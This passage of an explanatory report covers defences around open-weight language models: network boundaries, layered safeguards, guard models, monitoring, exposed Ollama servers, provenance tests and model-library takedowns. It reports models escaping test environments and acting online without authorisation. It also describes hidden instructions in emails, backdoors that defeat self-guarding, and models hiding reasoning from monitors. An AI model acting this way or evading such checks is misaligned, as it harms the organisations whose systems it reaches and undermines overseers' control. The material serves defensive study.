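These examples show that agents can do useful work behind a gateway. One agent traced an unwanted vibration of the beam to a pattern in one group of magnets and a single power supply, which staff then scheduled for inspection. But Du and colleagues work at the facility and report no attempts to attack its agents, so the examples provide little evidence of how well the gateways would withstand a determined intruder. An engineer can also specify a safe range for a motor's position, but not for the notes on a work order.

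### A boundary with a hole in it

In 2026, a misconfigured boundary let AI models into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases that the company found while reviewing records of its hacking tests. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from or through another company's test environment and broke into an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic later explained that Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

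The models in these tests were closed, and Anthropic could have retrained them, but that would not have fixed the environment. Anthropic had also switched off its normal safeguards against hacking, as testers usually do. This made the models much like an open-weight model whose holder has removed its refusals, with the network boundary as the main protection.

Telling a model in its prompt that it is offline does not disconnect it, so the utility should test its network boundary from the inside. An ordinary program on the inference server can try to reach an outside address every few minutes and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Staff should also run this test after every change to the network, because a change may open a gap in the boundary.

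Searching for further cases was also difficult. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic missed a fourth incident when it used AI agents to search 141,000 test records. The company then extended the search to 481 million records and found no others. A firewall's log would give investigators a second source, since it records connections even if nobody recognises them in the agent's account of its work.

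Two other cases from that summer need different remedies. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Correct settings may not contain a model with strong hacking skills, so the software that enforces the boundary also needs prompt security updates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. A connection test would have found nothing wrong, but a list of permitted destinations might have prevented the harm.

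### Why layers have to fail independently

Organisations use several safeguards because any one of them may fail. Suppose the utility has three safeguards, each of which lets 10% of attacks through. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If a shared fault defeats all three layers at once in 5% of cases, and the layers fail independently as before in the other 95%, the probability that an attack succeeds is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%. That is 51 times as high as without the shared fault. Even if each layer let through only 1% of attacks instead of 10% when the fault was absent, the total would still be slightly above 5%. A fourth layer with the same weakness would also leave it at about 5%, whereas one that the shared fault did not affect would reduce it to about 0.5%.

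The utility could easily have such a fault. One administrator's password might give access to the firewall, the broker and the work-order system, making it a single point of failure like the firewalls at the Polish wind and solar farms. The utility might also use the same model to write the drafts, check them for hidden instructions and summarise them for the supervisor. One well-written email could then compromise all three steps. Matsuoka describes a similar danger on a larger scale, in which many organisations run the same agent with the same hidden flaw and a single trigger sets off every copy.

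The utility can make the layers more independent by having them rely on different people and mechanisms. The network team manages the firewall, and a different team with separate passwords manages the broker. The broker uses fixed rules, the supervisor reads the original email, and someone has to turn the controller's switch by hand. The utility can add another layer, such as a guard model or an alarm for unusual activity, preferably one that doesn't use the frozen model's weights. The staff can then turn off one layer at a time and send a harmless test message with a hidden instruction to see whether the other layers still stop it.

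The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for such a system. Past failure rates may also make the layers seem more independent than they are, because an attacker who can practise on an identical copy of the model will look for the shared fault.

### Which jobs to give an agent

Government agencies recommend limiting an agent's work even when it has good safeguards. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance led by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary, since dropping it may be safer than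 automating it.

One of their fictional examples resembles the utility's situation. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its decisions. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The utility's broker would prevent much of this because it checks each proposal on arrival and cannot approve payments.

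The agencies also want a person to approve actions that have serious effects or are hard to reverse. According to TechInformed, their examples include resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting important records. Requests to delete logs should wait until somebody has reviewed them. NSA (2026), one of the six agencies, highlights the advice to introduce agents in stages and keep reassessing them as threats change. The utility could start by having the assistant write drafts for the clerk to compare with her own, and let it write to suppliers only after some months without trouble.

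The maintenance assistant probably counts as low-risk as long as it only writes drafts and sees only supplier emails. If it issued orders itself, it would affect a critical system through the technicians. The hospital's booking agent is harder to reconcile with the guidance, because it handles sensitive medical information in referral letters even if the hospital restricts its actions well. Read strictly, the agencies' advice rules out that use and many others where organisations choose an open model to keep sensitive data in-house.

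## Can filters and monitoring around the model stand in for a patch?

The action broker around the utility's maintenance assistant limits the damage from any flaw in the model, known or unknown. A filter can come closer to a repair because its owner can design it to block the inputs that trigger a particular flaw. Security teams have long done this for ordinary software and call it virtual patching.

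### Virtual patches in ordinary software

Suppose the order number field in a web shop's program has a fault that lets visitors send commands to the shop's database. The programmers need three weeks to fix it. In the meantime, the security team adds a rule to the web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the website. The rule accepts only digits in that field. The faulty program keeps running, but the attack no longer reaches it.

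The *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on web security, defines a virtual patch as a layer of policy enforcement that "prevents and reports the exploitation attempt of a known vulnerability". The idea is older than its use on websites. According to OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*, vendors of intrusion prevention systems coined the term, and others have called the method external or just-in-time patching. The SANS Institute (2018), which trains security staff, considers the word "patch" misleading because the vulnerable system remains unpatched.

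The order-number rule is very effective because every genuine order number consists of digits, so the team only has to recognise order numbers, not attacks. A language model has no input field with such a fixed format, so its owner needs a filter that can judge text.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model or classifier that checks another model's inputs or outputs. The surrounding software can block flagged inputs before they reach the model and withhold flagged outputs. The guard has its own weights, so a holder can replace it without changing the frozen model.

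An input guard can block a hidden instruction before it reaches the model. An output guard checks what the model produced, but a harmful answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem in the filters that protect its closed models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic replaced separate input and output filters with one that checks the answer together with the conversation. Paid testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, although the new rate is based on only two discoveries. The combined filter cost about 50% more to run.

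### Training a guard and updating it

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *BabelSafe* how they built BabelGuard, an open guard model. They first had a language model extract safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI. For each rule, they generated requests that broke it and closely related requests that complied, so that the guard would learn to judge the intention behind a request instead of reacting to alarming words. Five large models labelled every example, and the researchers kept the examples on which at least four agreed. People who checked a sample agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time, so some of the guard's apparent errors are probably disputable cases. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on data that included 31,000 of these examples.

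Many guards score each request and block those that score above a threshold set by the guard's owner. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues first decided how many refusals they could accept. For most of their comparisons, they set the threshold so that a filter flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and then measured how many attacks it caught.

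Other guards offer a simpler choice. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose setting, which treat borderline text differently. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for Taiwan, predicted that the strict setting would catch more harm but raise more false alarms. The strict setting isn't always better overall. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 87.1 on the loose setting and 78.9 on the strict one.

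When someone reports a new flaw in the frozen model, its holder can add a fixed rule within minutes that blocks the exact text in the report, but the rule will miss other wordings. Some guards, including BabelGuard's larger version and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read their rules as text with each check, so the holder can also add a sentence or two describing the flaw to those rules. Training the guard on new examples takes longer but can work much better.

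Zhao and colleagues measured the difference by leaving 10% of the rules out of BabelGuard's first round of training, then testing the guard on requests that subtly broke those rules.

| State of the guard | Violations caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule unknown to the guard | 56% | 6% |
| Rule supplied as text | 72% | 4% |
| Rule supplied as text, after training on examples | 96% | 18% |

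In the second round of training, the researchers mixed in about five examples for each old rule to keep the guard from forgetting it. The guard then did about equally well on old and new rules. It also caught most of the remaining violations, but its false alarms more than quadrupled, so a holder has to recheck the threshold after every update.

The safest way to do this is to run the new version in shadow, recording what it would have blocked without letting it block anything. Anthropic did this with a month of real traffic in December 2025. The utility could do the same with a few weeks of supplier emails.

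### How well the open guards perform

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on about 2,000 English and Chinese prompts and on the reasoning and answers four open models produced in response. The most balanced guard for prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. The most balanced guard for answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of harmful answers and flagged 14.8% of harmless ones.

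BabelSafe is a harder test, covering 13 language settings and including rules from AI legislation that are new to most guards. The table shows five of the guards that appear in both studies. TRACE reports an F1 score out of 100, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms. The BabelSafe columns show results for plainly worded requests, the share of violations caught when the researchers made them less obvious, and the average time per check on one data-centre processor.

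| Guard | TRACE, prompts (F1) | TRACE, answers (F1) | Plain violations caught | Plain harmless requests flagged | Less obvious violations caught | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.1 | 66.0 | 34% | 3% | 3% | 0.11 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5 | 62.9 | 30% | 4% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 85.5 | 81.5 | 48% | 12% | 5% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 88.4 | 83.6 | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0.33 |
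| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 87.0 | 81.4 | 94% | 27% | 72% | 13.3 |

The larger Qwen3Guard model scores well on TRACE but caught only 4% of the less obvious violations in BabelSafe. Much of gpt-oss-safeguard's lead comes from receiving the relevant rule with each request. The other guards in the table cannot use such a rule, so the comparison is unfair as a ranking. It is still useful to a holder who wants to block a newly reported flaw, because a guard with fixed categories may have no category for that flaw.

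The same guard can also score very differently from one test to another. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 score of 96.4 on one set of answers and 71.9 on another. Its developers plan to address the lower score in their next round of corrections. Determined attackers adapt to filters, and they can download an open guard as easily as the model it protects.

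Guards are especially prone to flagging harmless requests that look alarming. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on a thousand of the hardest such prompts from a public collection. Qwen3Guard models flagged 73% to 82% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%, compared with 7% and 15% for two guards built by the paper's own team. A hospital has many such requests, since doctors ask about overdoses and poisons every day.

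The evidence is mixed on whether guards work better in Chinese or English. Wu and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 guards did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones. In the *YuFeng-XGuard* comparison, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored lower in Chinese (82.7) than in English (89.4). The test material probably matters as much as the language, so a holder should test a guard on its own documents, in every language it receives.

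Delay depends on how much text the guard writes. A guard that returns one word can finish in a fraction of a second, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the rule first. Koutidis and colleagues used guards to check the input and output of an open-weight model that proposed responses to security alerts, running everything on a single Apple computer. The guards raised detection of hostile log entries from 25% to 94.5% and blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. But the median time per request rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds, because each accepted request now needed three model calls in a row. When the researchers used a much smaller model to decide which entries needed the full check, the median fell to 0.2 seconds and detection to 58%. A 14-second delay hardly matters for a work order that a supervisor will read later, but it would make a telephone service unusable.

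A holder can estimate what filters will cost to run before installing them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives such an estimate for the first version of Anthropic's system. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 real exchanges and counted the tokens that each filter would have to read and write.

### What a well-funded filter achieves

Anthropic's current system shows what these methods can achieve with a large budget. Cunningham and colleagues check every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model produces internally. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the classifier's score with the probe's. In the December trial, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the version published in 2025. It needed 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of filters.

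In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness in this system but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. At this system's rates, a service with 100,000 requests a day would run 5,500 second checks and refuse 50 requests daily.

An ordinary holder shouldn't expect these results, because Anthropic's filters cover a narrow subject and the company has huge amounts of real traffic to calibrate them on. But a holder of open weights can use a probe, the part of the design that takes the least computation, because they have the access to the model's internal numbers that a probe needs. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

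On a multilingual test in *PGuard* (2026), the best guard that used the internal signals of the open model it protected scored 0.835 for requests and 0.766 for answers. The best separate guards did better, scoring 0.869 and 0.793.

### Ten hostile requests among 100,000

Suppose a company's general-purpose assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its guard catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, which is much better than the guards in TRACE.

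The guard catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 hostile requests on an average day. It also flags 99,990 × 0.005 harmless ones, or about 500. The precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 9.5 ÷ 509.5, or about 1.9%. Staff must open about 54 alerts to find one attack. At five minutes each, the day's alerts take more than 42 hours to review.

People who hear "95% detection" tend to expect most alerts to be real because they overlook how rare attacks are. This is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied it to systems that watch computer networks for intruders and concluded that their false-alarm rate limits their performance. In the example, catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 2%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 16%.

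Published scores mislead for the same reason. In TRACE, 57% of the prompts are harmful, so about 93% of PolyGuard-8B's alerts on them are correct. With the same error rates, it would produce more than 9,000 false alerts a day at the company, and only about one alert in a thousand would be correct.

Attacks are more common on some services. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts the share of malicious requests in real deployments of language models at roughly 8%. If 8,000 of the company's requests were malicious, about 94% of the original guard's alerts would be correct. An organisation therefore has to estimate its own share of malicious requests before it can judge how reliable a guard's alerts are. An internal tool with known users probably has a far lower share than a public chatbot.

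### What a narrower task changes

Now suppose the company replaces its general assistant with a tool for one job, such as turning supplier emails into work orders. The tool receives 2,000 requests a day, and the guard still catches 95% of the hostile ones.

| Situation | Hostile requests a day | False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, 100,000 requests | 10 | 0.5% | 500 | 1.9% |
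| One task, same share of hostile requests | 0.2 | 0.5% | 10 | 1.9% |
| One task, more uniform text | 0.2 | 0.1% | 2 | 8.7% |
| One task, all ten hostile requests still arrive | 10 | 0.1% | 2 | 83% |

Reducing the traffic does not improve the precision if attacks fall in proportion, but it does reduce the number of alerts, and one person can easily read ten a day but could not read 500 carefully. A narrow task also tends to make the harmless text more uniform, which helps the guard recognise it. Koutidis and colleagues measured the table's false-alarm rate of 0.1% on computer logs. They found a single false alarm in 1,000 entries, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, and emails vary more than logs do.

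The last row describes attackers who target this particular tool and keep trying. The guard is most useful here, because almost every alert deserves attention. Narrowing the task also reduces the harm from attacks the guard misses, since the broker permits fewer actions.

### Watching traffic that never repeats

Monitoring an industrial plant is easier than monitoring a language model because the plant's equipment receives the same few commands every day. A command that a pump controller has never received before is suspicious for that reason alone. A language model constantly receives new sentences, so a monitor can't flag an input just because it is new.

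The holder can still find regular patterns by monitoring numbers instead of text. The utility knows roughly how many emails each supplier sends, how long the drafts usually are and how often the broker rejects a proposal. If the broker normally rejects one proposal a week and rejects six in an hour, something has changed, even if the guard flagged none of the emails. An alarm based on these numbers can work without interpreting language, but it won't detect a single well-written attack that leads to a permitted action.

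Monitors can also check the model's written reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that a model can set out dangerous instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, so a monitor that reads only answers would miss them. However, most guards performed worst when checking reasoning. Bengio and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model to avoid the reasoning a monitor flags may lead it to conceal suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted output.

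### A model as its own guard

The easiest guard to add is often the frozen model itself, because the holder has already installed it. Koutidis and colleagues used one model, Microsoft's Phi-4, both to analyse security alerts and to check its own inputs and outputs. This setup still caught most of the hostile entries, probably because the model had a much narrower question to answer as a guard and was told what to look for.

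But the guard then shares the assistant's faults, so the same text may cause both to fail. If someone planted a backdoor, its trigger would also reach both, and the guard might approve the input it was supposed to stop.

A holder can unknowingly choose a guard model that is closely related to the frozen model. Meta builds its Llama Guard models from its Llama models, and the larger version of BabelGuard is built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For somebody who runs a Qwen model, Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard-Qwen and the larger BabelGuard are therefore all relatives of the model they would guard. Fine-tuning changes how a guard behaves, but the guard may still have the base model's gaps in knowledge or any behaviour planted in it.

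Filters that use different methods can make more independent errors, even when they share a model. Cunningham and colleagues compared their filters' scores on thousands of attempted attacks. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe did with the larger classifier, even though the probe worked from inside the protected model. Combining the probe with that classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. These results don't show what would happen with a backdoor, which could distort the internal numbers that the probe reads. As a precaution, a holder can choose a guard from a different model family, send the same hostile test messages to both models and count how many fool both.

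### Logs, alerts and upkeep

NCSC advises organisations to work out how an attacker might exploit a system before deciding what to log. For the maintenance assistant, a useful record contains the email, the guard's score and version, the model's answer, the proposed action and the broker's decision. Koutidis and colleagues built a system that keeps each command, the model's reasons and the result together for every incident, so an investigator can follow one case from start to finish.

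A good log lets an operator apply a virtual patch to past inputs. When the utility learns of a new flaw and updates its guard, it can run the stored emails through the new version to check whether anyone used the flaw before the update. But the log also contains everything the model has read. For a hospital, that creates a second store of patients' letters, which needs its own access restrictions and deletion date.

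The holder also has to decide whether an alert blocks the request, holds it for a person to review or only records it. Automatic blocking takes no staff time, but at the company with the general assistant, it would turn away about 500 harmless requests a day. Holding every flagged request would require five or six full-time reviewers. A sensible compromise is to block the highest-scoring requests, have staff review the middle range and group alerts by sender, so that twenty suspicious messages from one account need only one review.

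Guards do little to help reviewers find the problem. Wu and colleagues tested whether guards that explain their verdicts could pick out the passages that justified those verdicts. The best score was below 15 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Reviewers should therefore see the whole message.

Missed attacks produce no alerts, and random checks will rarely find them. In the example with 100,000 requests a day, the guard misses one hostile request every two days. If staff read 1,000 random requests every day, they would find a missed attack about once every 200 days. They learn much more by regularly sending harmless test messages that the guard should stop.

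Someone has to own this work. An open guard is an open-weight model, so its developer can publish a better version but cannot install it for anyone. NCSC's rule that obsolete products should not implement security controls applies to neglected guards as well as old firewalls. The owner should pin the exact version in use, as Koutidis and colleagues did, because an unnoticed change to the downloaded files could alter the guard's verdicts. The owner should deploy a new version only after it passes the old tests.

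A small utility may prefer to pay for a hosted filter, which the supplier can update centrally. The utility would then have to send its emails to an outside company, and it may have chosen an open model to avoid doing that. A hosted filter may also not fit the task. OpenAI's moderation service caught no more than 1% of the violations in BabelSafe, presumably because the test's rules fell outside the service's categories.

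The web shop could delete its firewall rule after three weeks because the programmers had fixed the order-number field. The holder of a frozen model can fine-tune its copy or switch to another model. Otherwise the flaw is never fixed, and someone has to be responsible for the filter for as long as the model is in use.

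## What can model libraries, cloud hosts and network scans do about copies run by others?

Nobody has a list of every copy of a released model, who holds it and which systems it can reach. A water company starts its security work with a similar list of devices and connections, because it cannot protect a controller it has forgotten. Download counts cannot replace such a list for models. The best partial inventory comes from security companies that search the internet for machines whose owners have left a model publicly accessible.

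### Counting exposed copies

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet, carried out the largest such search. They looked for computers running the Ollama software. Anyone can query an exposed Ollama server to find out which models it has and what they can do.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly a third of the hosts were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and together produced nearly 76% of the observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared exactly once.

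The number of servers open at any one time is therefore much smaller than 175,000. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) examined one day in September 2025 and found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. More than half were in one Amazon network, where most hosts offered at least 49 services. Ordinary servers rarely offer that many, so Censys suspected that these hosts were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Excluding the suspicious hosts left 10,600, of which only about 1,500 answered a test question. SentinelLABS' account mentions no filter for decoys, so some of its 175,000 hosts may not be real users' machines.

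About 48% of the hosts in the long study advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run code or fetch data. SentinelLABS considers tool calling the most serious risk when the server also requires no login, because a stranger could type an instruction directly instead of hiding it in an email. The label means that a server supports tool calling, but it doesn't show which tools the owner has connected. At least 201 hosts used a standard prompt with instructions to ignore safety limits.

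Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common model families by every measure the researchers used. The files were also similar, since 72% of the compressed models stored each weight in about four bits and 48% of hosts had the same specific format. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw could therefore affect many machines, but one tested workaround would also help many people who hold copies.

### Which copies the scans miss

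A scan reaches only machines that accept connections from the internet. It would miss the hospital's booking agent behind its firewall, a model on a laptop, and a model running on vLLM or another serving program the researchers did not look for. The fraudster has no reason to expose his copy. The results therefore describe careless holders much better than careful or hostile ones.

Even on machines they can reach, the researchers see a model's name but not its weights. An owner can rename a model, and two servers that report the same name may run differently fine-tuned versions. The owner is also often hard to identify. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

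The careless holders still matter for misuse, because criminals can use their machines. SentinelLABS points out that someone can use an exposed server to write spam for free while the owner pays for the electricity. If the server is in a private home, traffic sent through it may also look like an ordinary person's traffic. Persuading owners to close their servers would take this free computing power away from people who could not easily run a model themselves.

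### Repairing the software around the weights

A holder can still repair flaws in the software that runs a model, such as one in Ollama that became public in May 2026. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, estimated in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet. When Ollama converted an uploaded model file, it relied on the amount of data stated in the file without checking it. If the file overstated the amount, Ollama read on into neighbouring memory, which could hold other users' conversations and the keys to other services. An attacker could retrieve this material without logging in.

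Ollama's developers fixed the flaw with ordinary programming, adding a check of the stated size against the real one. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) gives 0.17.1 as the first safe version. Cyera also advised holders to block outside access, put a login gateway in front of Ollama and replace any keys that might have leaked. The first two are compensating controls of the kind a water company might use.

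Warning users about the flaw took much longer than fixing it. Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February. The next day, the researcher who had found the flaw cautioned that users would not know how urgent the update was unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix. The flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2026-7482, only on 1 May, 65 days after the proposed fix. Cyera had applied in March to MITRE, which runs the numbering system, but got the number from another authorised body.

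Automatic updates normally shorten such delays, but Ollama's updater for Windows had security flaws. It did not check that an update was genuine, so an attacker who could interfere with the connection could install malicious software. The Hacker News reported in May that the flaws were still unpatched more than 90 days after they were disclosed to Ollama, and that the interim advice was to turn automatic updates off. Windows users who followed this advice had to watch for new versions and install them by hand.

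SentinelLABS says an Ollama server is closed to the network until its owner changes a setting, but Cyera says it is open by default. If Cyera is right about even some kinds of installation, many owners may not know that strangers can use their models.

### How to recognise a copy

Before a library can remove a flawed model, or a host can warn its customers about one, it has to recognise the model. An exact copy is easy to recognise by its hash. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the hash, and most models on exposed servers are compressed.

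A watermark is a hidden mark that a developer adds on purpose. Some methods add it as the model chooses its words, using software that a user can switch off. More durable methods train the mark into the weights, for example by teaching the model to give an unusual response to a secret question or to favour certain words slightly. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) sorts the common modifications that such a mark must survive into four groups: quantization (storing the weights less precisely), pruning (deleting some of them), merging with another model, and fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that all four can make current watermarks undetectable.

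*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a watermark that fine-tuning weakened but merging two fine-tuned versions partly restored. The mark was always more detectable in merged models than in models that had only been fine-tuned, which was not true of an earlier method. This helps with ordinary holders who merge models to improve them. It is weaker evidence that the mark would survive someone trying to erase it, and watermarks cannot help with models published without one.

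Other methods need no preparation by the developer. Before training, a developer fills a new model with random numbers. Two models that started separately have unrelated numbers, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps much of the pattern it inherited. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this difference to test whether two models are related. The test measures how similar the models are, then repeats the measurement on altered versions that would have been equally likely if the models were unrelated. If they are unrelated, the chance that the real pair is more similar than all of 999 altered pairs is 1 in 1,000.

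A second version of the test compares the models' internal signals instead. It still works when someone has rearranged the weights to disguise their origin, and it can identify individual parts that one model took from another. For example, it showed how Meta cut down Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B. Both versions require the weights of both models, which a library has but someone investigating a hosted service from outside does not.

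An investigator can test a hosted service by comparing its answers with those of the suspected original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends the same varied prompts to both models and to unrelated control models, which show how often answers match by coincidence. If the suspected copy matches the original significantly more often than it matches the closest control, it probably descends from the original. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order of the original model's training documents. This test is expensive to run and needs a record of that order, which developers may not want to disclose because of copyright claims.

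Scale is a problem for all these comparisons. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public repositories on 26 November 2026. If it compared each of them with one flawed model, using a test that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 unrelated models, it would get more than 3,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but take more computation, and thousands of new models may arrive every day. Casper and colleagues say current methods also work poorly for models with several parents and for distillation, in which a new model learns from another's answers without inheriting its weights. None of the prominent open-weight developers whose technical reports they examined mentioned using provenance methods for safety.

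A match also shows only where a model came from. Fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from one descendant and made it worse in another, so somebody still has to test each one for it. Nobody can run any of these tests on a copy they cannot reach. If the police seized the fraudster's computer, they could use the test to find out which model he had used, but not to find him in the first place.

### Where intermediaries have control

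Several kinds of company stand between a developer and the people who use its model, and each has a view of different copies.

| Intermediary | What it can observe | What it can do | Which use it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model library | Files, uploaders and download counts | Require users to accept conditions, add labels, remove files and accounts | Files people already have or share elsewhere |
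| Inference provider, which runs the model for customers | Requests, answers and account histories | Add filters, limit use and suspend accounts | Customers who leave or run their own copy |
| Cloud provider, which rents out computers | Customers, payments, rented machines and their network connections | Check customers, disconnect machines and end contracts | Copies on privately owned computers |
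| Network scanner | Servers open to the internet and the model names they report | Warn owners and network operators | Everything behind a firewall |

### Removals and what happened afterwards

Civitai, a library for image-generating models, carried out one of the largest documented removals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 downloadable model variants for making images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai.

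Civitai banned such models in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to pressure from payment companies and new laws. Two researchers at the University of Zurich found that the site then deleted at least 50,000 models.

Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where they had names such as "Test model" and did not appear in searches for celebrities. The users who saved them ran a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new address. The journalist found the copies by entering the researchers' data, which included the files' hashes, on that website. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to block the uploads, at least until somebody altered the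 files.

About a tenth of the models known to have been deleted reappeared on Hugging Face, though others may have survived elsewhere. The ban therefore probably made the models harder for casual users to find but did little to stop people who knew about the archive.

Removal also depends on how actively a library looks for harmful models. In July 2025, journalists alerted Hugging Face to models for making sexual images of celebrities. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company deleted some of them but left others up, along with the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. A year later, the nonprofit AI Forensics tested image-editing tools on the site. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that seven of the nine most popular would undress a woman in a photograph on request, and that only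 3% of the audited tools had any moderation. Many such tools run on Hugging Face's own cloud service, where the company could filter requests and images as well as delete files.

A library that hosts language models first has to decide what to forbid. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests can also be useful to legitimate security testers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the site had more than 6,500 models in July with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. A similar version by the same person stayed up, with a form for users to accept conditions before downloading it. Another person's version, described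 on its page as built for offensive cybersecurity, was also still up in November.

Such a form may discourage a few people, and it gives the library a record of who asked for the file, but it does not stop anyone willing to click "accept". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the resulting model to everybody is a different matter. His distinction supports removing these models from libraries, even though removal cannot be complete.

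Libraries act more decisively when a file is plainly malicious. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned every public repository on Hugging Face and found traps in five. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) explains that two contained a hidden program for controlling the victim's computer. Their creator had altered the template that formats conversations so that every answer began with a command to start the program. The other three targeted agents. Hugging Face disabled all five, but people had downloaded them at least 2,428 times, and one copy remained available in Ollama's library. The researcher published a tool that removes the traps and leaves the weights unchanged. The tool could find the traps because they were in identifiable parts of the file, unlike a backdoor in the weights.

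Some people now copy models before anyone removes them. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that distributes models over BitTorrent and gives members extra credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left. On 30 November the archive listed 33 items, including 23 models that don't refuse requests. All the files matched originals that were still available on Hugging Face without restrictions.

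A larger project, Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, offers to mirror hundreds of thousands of models so that nobody can take them down, but it may not succeed. Most of the popular models on its front page were listed with between one and nine people sharing them, and a torrent stops working when the last person with a complete copy goes offline. The most popular models will almost certainly survive removal from a library because so many people have copies, but an obscure variant may disappear if its library removes it early.

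### Companies that run models for others

An inference provider handles every request to the models it hosts, so it can do more than a model library. It can filter requests, close accounts and, if researchers report a new flaw, switch all its customers to a corrected version at once, as the developer of a closed model would.

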